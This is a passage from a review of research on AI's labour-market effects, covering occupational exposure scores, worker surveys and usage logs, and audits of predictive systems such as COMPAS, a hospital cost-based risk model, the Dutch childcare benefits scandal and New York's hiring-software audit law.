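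Since each kind of knowledge is worth more when the other is plentiful, good personal advice cannot make up for the loss of general knowledge. If people readily cut back their own effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes. People can therefore be worse off with very accurate AI than with moderately accurate AI. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. Acemoglu and colleagues call the technology "agentic", but in their model it only makes recommendations. By the definitions used for the three waves, this requires only a chatbot that knows the investor's circumstances.

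The outcome depends on how much effort people give up, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) argues that researchers still need to measure this. It cites, as partial evidence, a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The fall fits the theory, but programmers may also have stopped asking questions that the site had already answered many times, which would reduce the general stock of knowledge very little.

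Agents that act for people may also change how buyers and sellers find each other. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, imagine consumers' agents dealing directly with businesses' agents. Someone who stays with a mediocre tax preparer because explaining her finances to a new one would take too long could have her agent explain them. A caterer could let an agent handle the unusual requests that now need a phone call. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, this displaces staff who answer enquiries, and any new work would have to come from the extra trade.

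Who gains depends on whether the agents can deal with anyone. On an open network, small firms could win customers without paying a platform such as Amazon or Expedia for access. If a few companies control the agents and decide whom they may deal with, those companies could collect the fees instead. The caterer might no longer employ someone to answer the phone. She might spend the savings on another cook, or she might pay them to the company that runs her customers' agents. All ten authors work at Microsoft, and they name its Copilot as one of the assistants on which such a closed system could be built. Their paper makes its argument without a formal model or an estimate of how many jobs would be lost or created.

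## Job ratings and surveys: which work each wave was expected to reach and which it reached

In the economists' models, AI's effect on a worker depends on which of her tasks it takes over. Researchers have tried to identify those tasks by rating the tasks of almost every occupation for "exposure" to AI. Most researchers start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists some 19,000 tasks. Machine learning, language models and agents now have separate exposure scores, so it should be possible to see whether each kind of AI reaches different jobs from the one before.

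### How an exposure score is built

A widely used score of occupations' exposure to language models comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted tasks into three classes. A task is directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. It is partly exposed if that would require further software built on the model, and otherwise it is not exposed. The main version of the score assigns these classes values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and averages them across an occupation's tasks, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones.

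As an invented example, the employee who handles complaints at the phone company might have five tasks.

| Task | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Write replies to complaints | 2 | 1 |
| Correct charges in the billing system | 2 | 0.5 |
| Deal with angry customers at the counter | 2 | 0 |
| Summarise the week's complaints for a manager | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch replacement handsets from the stockroom | 1 | 0 |

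Her score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8, or 0.5. A task counts as exposed if AI would make her much faster at it, even if she still has to do it, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do half her job.

The rating of 0.5 for partly exposed tasks is a convention. Her score would be 0.38 with a rating of 0 and 0.63 with a rating of 1. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents an index with a similar weight, states that the weight "is not an empirical quantity". The choice of weight greatly affects the headline figures. Eloundou and colleagues found that 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed if only ChatGPT by itself counts, 19% if software built on such models counts at the conventional half weight, and up to 49% if that software counts in full.

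Exposure ratings also depend on who assigns them. GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same label to only about two thirds of tasks. When software built on the model counted in full, 15 occupations were fully exposed according to the human raters' labels and 86 according to GPT-4's. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. They also found that barbers scored oddly high when every task counted equally, regardless of its importance to the job.

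### Scores from the predictive wave

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compared seven job scores. The oldest, by Frey and Osborne (2017), rates each job as a whole. They judged by hand whether computers could take over 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to about 700, based on traits such as persuasion and finger dexterity. Telemarketers and insurance underwriters scored highest, and well-paid jobs tended to score low.

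In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) instead asked what machine learning specifically could do. They had online workers rate 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, such as whether enough data existed and how routine the activity was. On a scale from 1 to 5 for suitability for machine learning, concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, and massage therapists lowest, at 2.78. Most occupations fell in a much narrower range because nearly all mix suitable and unsuitable tasks. Economists scored 3.46, almost exactly the average. The scores' correlation with pay was −0.14, so well-paid and badly paid jobs looked about equally suitable.

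According to Steele and Cruz, the economist Michael Webb (2020) took verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and counted how often similar pairs appeared in O\*NET's task descriptions. Wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians ranked highest. Steele and Cruz suspect that the method favours hardware and scientific tools because they are easier to patent than many uses of a language model.

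In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans scored each occupation's exposure to AI by the human abilities it uses. They asked 2,000 online workers which of 52 abilities related to each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how much the job uses each one and how important it is. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries scored highest. Of the scores that Steele and Cruz compared by salary, this one rises most steeply with pay.

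According to Frey and Osborne, well-paid workers had little to fear from machine learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated them about as exposed as everyone else, and Felten and colleagues rated them more exposed than most. All of these scores appeared before ChatGPT. Steele and Cruz found little agreement among the job rankings of Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Webb. When language models arrived, researchers had not agreed on which jobs the previous technology would affect.

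### The forecast about radiologists

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is probably the best-known forecast of the predictive wave. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. An exposure score would have been less alarming at the time. Agrawal and colleagues counted two affected tasks out of a radiologist's 29, which gives a score of 7% if all tasks are weighted equally.

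That figure is too comforting. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that a simple average gives a task someone does all day the same weight as one she does occasionally. If reading scans filled half a radiologist's day, her exposure by time would be 50%. Software that halved her reading time would save a quarter of her hours, and the hospital could read the same number of scans with three quarters of the staff. But if cheaper and faster reading led doctors to order a third more scans, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before.

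Hinton was wrong to predict the future of a whole job from one of its tasks, but he could still have been right about how well software would read images. One occupation is also too little evidence to judge how good the early scores were. Radiologists are doctors, with licences and legal responsibility, and a clerk whose work was equally exposed might have had less protection.

### Scores for language models

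Eloundou and colleagues gave office work the highest exposure ratings. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) averages their scores by broad occupational group and reports 0.07 for construction and extraction and 0.74 for computer and mathematical occupations. Jobs that depend on writing and programming scored higher than jobs that depend on science and critical thinking.

Exposure also rose with the preparation a job requires, but fell at the highest level. The share of workers in occupations where more than half the work was exposed was zero for jobs that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, 34.5% for jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, and 26.5% for those that need a master's or more.

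The 2018 machine-learning score, by contrast, was unrelated to pay. Part of the apparent shift towards better-paid work may come from a change in the rating criteria. Both methods rate work activities against a list of criteria, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues' raters marked an activity down if mistakes would have serious consequences, which lowers the scores of some well-paid jobs. The 2023 rubric covered only time and quality.

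A better test keeps the method fixed and changes only the technology. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) did this in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* by recalculating their earlier score with nine of the ten AI applications set to zero, leaving only language modelling. The new score had a correlation of 0.979 with the old one. The ranking hardly changed below the top 20, but only four of the new top 20 occupations had been in the original top 20. Telemarketers now came first, and 14 of the 20 were kinds of university teacher.

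By this method, a general AI forecast from before ChatGPT and a forecast about language models pick out nearly the same jobs. But the method may be too coarse to detect a difference. It describes every occupation by the same 52 abilities, and several of the ten original applications, such as reading comprehension and translation, already concerned language.

### Scores for agents

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) is based on what people had already built for agents rather than on what agents could do. Someone who wants an agent to do a job repeatedly can write a "skill" file, which contains a short description of the job followed by instructions. Lee and colleagues collected about 888,000 of these files from GitHub, a code-sharing website. They used software to convert each description and each O\*NET task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured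 how similar each task was to each file. An occupation's score is the average similarity for its tasks, weighted by their importance.

Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons scored lowest, at 0.041, and dermatologists, who also interpret images of a sort, were in the bottom 20. The regression implies that among jobs that need a bachelor's degree, a job with twice the pay scores about 0.025 higher, which is substantial when the median score is 0.11. Among jobs that need a master's or more, it scores about 0.013 lower. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly trained work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may have more freedom to delay writing it down.

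They also compared their ranking with Frey and Osborne's by dividing the occupations they scored into high and low halves. Of the occupations in at least one high group, a third were in both, which is about what chance would produce. If two unrelated groups each contain half of all occupations, a quarter of occupations will be in both and three quarters in at least one. They take the overlap as a sign that agents reach different jobs from those expected, but it shows only that the old forecast is close to useless for predicting the new ranking, in either direction.

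The agent ranking is closer to the one for language models, and its correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' score is 0.47. Both give manual work low scores. Lee and colleagues' "adoption index" measures how similar two texts are, not how much agents are used. A programmer may publish a skill file for writing production schedules without any production manager ever using it. People who share files on GitHub are also likely to automate programming first, so it isn't surprising that programmers came top. The results held up on files from the marketplace of the agent company Manus, but its contributors are presumably early adopters as well.

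*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* takes a more theoretical approach. Its score combines how well agents can do each task with how much of the surrounding workflow they can coordinate. The paper argues that earlier scores treated every task as something AI could complete separately. Adding coordination makes sense if agents do handle whole workflows. But the paper gives agents higher coordination values because they are supposed to coordinate work internally, so part of the difference between agents and chatbots is assumed.

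Another 2026 score, by Tomei and Teeselink, rates whether an AI system could learn a task by reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many agents. Lee and colleagues report that gas plant operators and railway conductors rate as highly exposed on this score, but tend not to on scores of exposure to language models.

| Score | Made from | Among the highest-rated jobs | Rating of better-paid jobs |
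|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Judgements about whole jobs | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters | Lower |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Statements about work activities | Concierges, mechanical drafters | About the same |
| Webb | Titles of AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators | Higher |
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities linked to AI applications | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | Higher |
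| Eloundou and colleagues | Time a language model could save | Survey researchers, writers | Higher |
| Lee and colleagues | Instruction files for agents | Computer programmers, software testers | Higher, except in jobs needing a master's or more |

In the scores for language models and agents, desk work is more exposed than manual work, and exposure stops rising at the highest levels of education. The scores are weaker evidence that each wave affected a new set of jobs, because those made before ChatGPT differ from one another more than Felten and colleagues' score changed when they adapted it to language models.

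### What workers use AI for

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) checked several of these forecasts against a nationally representative US survey. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the survey asks workers for their occupation, then shows them its ten most important work activities. Workers pick the activities they regularly do and then those for which they use generative AI. The researchers asked these questions four times between August 2025 and May 2026.

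One paper describes generative AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Use is highest in management, business, finance and computing and lowest in personal services. Scores of expected exposure to AI account for 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks, depending on the score used.

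Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure would suggest. Bick and colleagues think weaker technical skills or data privacy rules may be the reason. Some jobs with low exposure have high adoption, and these tend to give workers a lot of freedom over how they work. Adoption also varies within occupations. A score that gives each occupation a single number can't explain why one person uses AI and another with the same job title and tasks doesn't.

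Use also varies by country. *Who uses Generative AI?* (2026), from the EU agency Eurofound, reports that 32.7% of people in the EU used generative AI in 2025, from 17.8% in Romania to 48.4% in Denmark. These figures include use outside work. Different mixes of jobs may account for some of the gap, but exposure scores are based on occupation, so a Danish accountant and a Romanian one get similar scores.

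The comparison is a little unfair to the oldest scores, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues were asking where machine learning in general would be useful, while the survey asks only about generative AI. A survey like this one would also be a poor way to measure the first wave, since employees know whether they opened a chatbot this week but may not know whether a forecasting model set their shifts or chose which customers they should call.

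### What usage logs add

AI companies also have records of what people ask their systems to do. Anthropic sorts requests to its model Claude by O\*NET task and into five patterns of use. It classes three patterns as augmentation, in which users ask Claude to check their work, teach them something or refine a draft with them. It classes the other two as automation, in which users hand over the task and give little or no further input.

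Steele and Cruz report that in August 2025, about 40% of requests in Claude's chat product were automation, compared with about 70% of requests through the programming interface, which businesses mainly use to build Claude into their own software. The chat figure had been 43% in January 2025, so chat users were not handing over more as the models improved. Part of the gap between the two channels is probably because there is often nobody at a keyboard to discuss the draft when a company's program sends a request.

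The 70% is a share of requests, and one program can send thousands of them a day, so the figure doesn't measure how much of their work businesses had automated. The automation category also includes tasks on which the user made small corrections, so the share of requests in which the user handed over a whole task with no further input was lower.

The logs also give a distorted picture of which jobs use AI. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The researchers attribute much of this to how the companies classify conversations. An O\*NET task usually combines an activity with its purpose, such as editing a legal brief, but the classification software has only the text of the chat, not the user's job, so it tends to assign a generic label. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are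 classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the logs and 22% in the survey.

Researchers have to add their own assumptions to turn logs into exposure scores. In the week of data that Steele and Cruz used, about 85% of tasks had no Claude requests. They assume that AI could do 5% of each of these tasks, and up to 80% of the tasks that people brought to Claude most often. On their measure, jobs that involve helping people were the most exposed broad type, partly because so many requests were for lesson plans. Yet teaching and advising were also among the few kinds of work in which users mostly kept control. A high score for these jobs may mean only that many teachers use Claude to prepare lessons.

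The survey is the better guide to who uses AI at work because it records each person's job. But people may not remember, or may not want to admit, how much of a task they hand over to AI, so the logs are better for measuring that.

### What workers want agents to do

Before AI agents were common, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers what they wanted from them in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 people in 104 occupations talked about their work in a short recorded interview and then answered questions about tasks they knew. For each task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their jobs, then rated how much they would want an AI system to do it for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

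For 46.1% of the 844 tasks, the average rating of desire for automation was above 3, the middle of the scale, which stands for "moderately". Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, so support was mild at best. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Tasks had no more than about eight ratings each on average, so the result for any single task is unreliable.

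Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate how well existing systems could handle each task. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with how much workers wanted the tasks automated. Workers' wishes didn't match use either, as the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26% of Claude's chat traffic at about that time.

The survey also asked how much human involvement each task needed, from none to continuous. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership with the AI. The experts thought AI agents could do most of the tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents. They rated mathematicians among the few who would have to stay involved throughout, although two years earlier GPT-4 had rated all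 of mathematicians' tasks as directly exposed. These ratings describe the agents of early 2025 and soon became outdated.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have hidden their views because they worried about their jobs or about being watched. An employer who buys an agent needn't follow its employees' wishes, so the survey is more useful for predicting where agents will meet resistance than where they will spread.

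### From exposure to jobs and pay

An occupation with a high exposure score may gain or lose jobs. Felten and colleagues make this point about telemarketers, who top their list of occupations exposed to language models. Software could suggest what a telemarketer should say next, or it could make the call. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* links exposure to official US employment projections for 2023 to 2033 and finds both outcomes. Among occupations that do exposed work, the projections show accountants and information security analysts growing in number and payroll clerks and customer service representatives declining. These projections are also forecasts, so they can't settle whether exposure leads to more jobs or fewer.

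Exposure scores are no better at predicting how AI will affect pay. Researchers find that exposure rises with wages because well-paid jobs contain many exposed tasks, but AI could raise or lower those wages. Two employees could both score 0.5, one because software can fill in her forms and the other because it can handle her difficult cases. Autor and Thompson's argument implies that the first employee's pay would rise and the second's would fall. The payroll studies, which group occupations by exposure before comparing employment, would put both employees in the same group.

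The scores also leave out work that doesn't exist yet. They are based on tasks people already do, so they can show what AI might take over but not the new tasks that, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, would offset the loss. If the phone company hires someone to check the refunds its agent issues, the employment figures will include her long before O\*NET lists her work.

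## Audits and public inquiries: predictive systems that decide about people

Predictive AI mostly affects people who don't use it, such as the defendants, patients and job applicants it scores, so surveys of workers reveal little about it. Researchers have studied it mainly through audits, which compare the scores with what later happened and count the errors in each group. The calculation is simple, but the scores are usually hard to obtain.

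### The audit of COMPAS

COMPAS is software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It converts the answers to 137 questions, some from the defendant and some from criminal records, into scores from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the exact calculation secret, according to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica.

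ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses data from Broward County, Florida, which the journalists chose partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of 18,610 people. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The journalists counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, and any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending. They could follow 7,214 defendants for the full two years.

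| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS had a false alarm rate of 45% for black defendants, flagging 805 of the 1,795 who did not reoffend, and 23% for white defendants, flagging 349 of 1,488. It also missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black reoffenders. When ProPublica compared defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later offending, it estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

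Northpointe analysed the same data and, in its *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that its scores were racially biased. The company relied partly on predictive parity, meaning that a flag indicates the same risk whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own table largely supports this claim. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

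Later researchers found faults in ProPublica's work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders in the two-year data. This mistake inflates the reoffending rates and the figures of 63% and 59%, but it does not affect the false alarm rates, which count only people who did not reoffend. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* challenges the 45% estimate. It argues that COMPAS depends on age in a more complicated way than Northpointe has stated, and that the score does not necessarily depend on race once age is handled properly. If black defendants were younger on average, a crude adjustment for age would attribute some of the effect of age to race. But nobody disputes that COMPAS wrongly flagged a much larger share of black defendants, whether or not its formula uses race.

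### How both sides could be right

Northpointe and ProPublica measured different things, and the two measures usually conflict. Suppose 50% of the 1,000 defendants in group A reoffend, and 20% of the 1,000 in group B do. Suppose also that, in both groups, 60% of the people a score flags reoffend (its precision) and it flags 70% of all reoffenders (its catch rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
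| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the score flags (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone the score flags (reoffenders flagged ÷ 0.6) | 583 | 233 |
| False alarms | 233 | 93 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 47% | 12% |

A judge who sees a flag can expect the same 60% risk in either group, which is Northpointe's test. A person who is not going to reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag in group A, which is ProPublica's complaint. In general, if b is the share of a group that reoffends, v the precision and c the catch rate,

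false alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × c

When v and c are the same for two groups, the false alarm rates can match only if b does too. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, cite the general theorem. When two groups have different rates of reoffending, a score that is equally well calibrated for both cannot also give them equal false alarm rates. (A perfect score could, but none exists.)

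In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS's false alarm rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If its precision and catch rate for black defendants had been the same as for white defendants, the false alarm rate for black defendants would have been 38% by the formula. The difference in reoffending therefore explains most of the gap, but COMPAS also flagged black defendants more readily, catching 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders.

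The theorem also applies to a judge who doesn't use a computer. If she is as precise and as thorough with one group as with the other, and the groups reoffend at different rates, her false alarm rates will differ. So a gap in false alarm rates doesn't by itself show that machine learning made the courts less fair. The gap is easier to measure when every defendant has a score.

A court could equalise the false alarms by setting a higher cut-off for group A. It would then release some people from group A while jailing people from group B with the same estimated risk, and it would release more people from group A who go on to reoffend. Choosing between these results is a matter of judgement rather than prediction.

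Both measures also treat an arrest as proof of a crime and no arrest as proof of innocence. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, as Wang and colleagues argue, some black defendants are counted as reoffenders for conduct that goes unrecorded when white defendants do it. Northpointe's roughly equal precision would then hide a bias against black defendants that neither side's calculation could detect.

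### A health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had much better access for their 2019 study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At one large academic hospital, they obtained the software's scores, its input data, the outcome it was supposed to predict, and patients' medical records. The sample covered 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

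The hospital automatically referred patients with scores in the top 3% to the programme. Black patients at that cut-off had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. The software did not use race as an input.

The bias came from what the model predicted. The developer had trained it to forecast each patient's medical costs in the coming year, reasonably assuming that sick people cost more. Its cost forecasts were close to unbiased. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost about $1,800 less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, distrust of doctors and discrimination all reduce the care that black patients receive.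 A model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore still have given black patients lower scores than white patients who were just as ill.

An audit like ProPublica's could have missed this if the auditor had used costs as the outcome. The usual comparison of scores with outcomes works only if the outcome is what people care about.

In the study's main estimate, removing the bias would raise the share of black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until those at the margin are equally ill. The simulation uses information about patients' health that no forecaster has in advance, so it overstates what better software could do. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the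 highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

Chicago Booth reports that the developer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted health. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%. Adding more data to the cost model would not necessarily have had the same effect. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when a model predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters, an extra risk factor can improve the forecast of the stand-in while worsening the forecast of that outcome.

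### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a prediction combined with a harsh rule caused the harm. From 2013, the tax office used a model to flag childcare benefit claims that might be wrong or fraudulent. Wang and colleagues report that the system led to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents, leaving some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many decisions relied on incorrect data, and parents had no effective way to contest them.

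The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax office had acted unlawfully and discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch national as one of the model's risk indicators. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, concentrated on how the state treated parents once they were under suspicion. Under the tax office's reading of the law, a parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare bill might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The administrative courts upheld that reading for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

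Officials had also investigated groups of parents because they used a childcare agency suspected of fraud, and this did not require a risk score. Saying that an algorithm accused 30,000 parents therefore puts too much blame on the software. Under the all-or-nothing rule, even a correct prediction that a form contained a mistake could ruin a family, whereas under a milder rule a wrongly flagged parent might only have had to send in a missing receipt.

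An auditor with only the scores and the applicants' nationalities could have found the discrimination, but not the repayment rule. Finding the rule required a committee that could summon the people who applied it.

### A good prediction is not yet a good decision

Narayanan and Kapoor, with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, use cases like these to argue against predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the health-care software. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why theirs is an exception.

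Their main argument is that the best prediction need not lead to the best decision. A college might use a model to find students who are likely to drop out and offer them tutoring. One student may score high because he is struggling, and another because she is moving to a different city. The model can be right about both, but tutoring can help only the student who is struggling. To spend its money well, the college needs to know how much tutoring would change each student's chances of staying, which a dropout forecast doesn't measure.

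A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome being predicted. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail for a defendant can make reoffending more likely. Similarly, a lender that charges a risky borrower more makes it harder for her to repay. The records used to train a model also reflect the effects of past decisions. One hospital model rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital because doctors had sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the score to send such patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

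Kleinberg and colleagues, economists who favour prediction, pointed out that some decisions need only a forecast. For example, whether to carry an umbrella depends on the chance of rain, and carrying it doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem of this kind. That may be too strong, because a bank offering a fixed loan at a fixed rate comes fairly close. It mainly needs to know who will repay, although the loan's terms also affect whether borrowers do.

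Models also often perform worse outside the setting they were built in. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for pretrial decisions, was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 places. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Epic, a health-technology company, sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, where guessing would give 0.5. An independent study found 0.63.

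COMPAS did about as well. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, it scored the reoffender as riskier about 64% of the time in ProPublica's data. As a yes-or-no prediction, it was right for about 65% of defendants, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such tools as only slightly more accurate than random guessing. That is a little harsh, but accuracy this low is a weak basis for keeping someone in jail.

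### The case that people do worse

Wang and colleagues give a fair account of the argument that a weak algorithm may still be better than whoever would otherwise decide. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased. An algorithm has a stated target, whereas people seldom write down what they are trying to achieve. It is also easier for a developer to change a model than for an employer to change a prejudiced manager.

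The evidence on accuracy mostly favours statistical methods. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons of statistical and professional predictions in health and human behaviour. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and the professionals did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. The bail simulations that Agrawal and colleagues cited suggest the gains could be large, but the simulations had to use data on released defendants to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them.

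The health-care study, usually cited against algorithms, offers more direct evidence. The hospital's software prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients with scores above the 55th percentile, but it did not make the final decision. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a share of 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors' choices also depended on eligibility rules and other things that the records don't show, so this isn't a clean comparison of doctors and software. Still, retraining the model did far more to correct the bias than asking doctors to review its results.

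Complicated software is not always more accurate than simpler methods. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, as did a simple formula with two inputs. A court that wants consistency could use the formula, which a defendant can read and check, instead of buying a secret one.

Many institutions give the score to a person, who then makes the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested this arrangement in a field experiment on admissions to a selective college. It found no sign that an arbitrary choice between two models changed which applicants the staff admitted. This is reassuring about one danger, but the paper warns against concluding too much from it. Institutions have repeatedly used human oversight requirements to justify systems without fixing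 their other problems.

### New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (2024) describes as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool.

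The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. Auditors often judge the results by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule", under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an example in which women have the highest rate, with 25% getting an offer, so at least 20% of men should get one.

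This test measures less than ProPublica's because it leaves out what happened afterwards. A tool that chose applicants at random would pass easily. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, so an employer could publish a clean audit of software that rejected everyone over 50.

Few employers have published audits or candidate notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and that employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published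 audit may therefore be breaking the law, but it may also fall outside the law or use no such tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools because of the law.

Most of the published audits met the 80% rule, but this is weak evidence about hiring software in general. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers suspected that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit.

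The city did little to change that calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a New York State Comptroller audit, published in December 2025, called the first two years of enforcement of the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". The state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

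### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts may force more disclosure than New York's law has. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He claims that its screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

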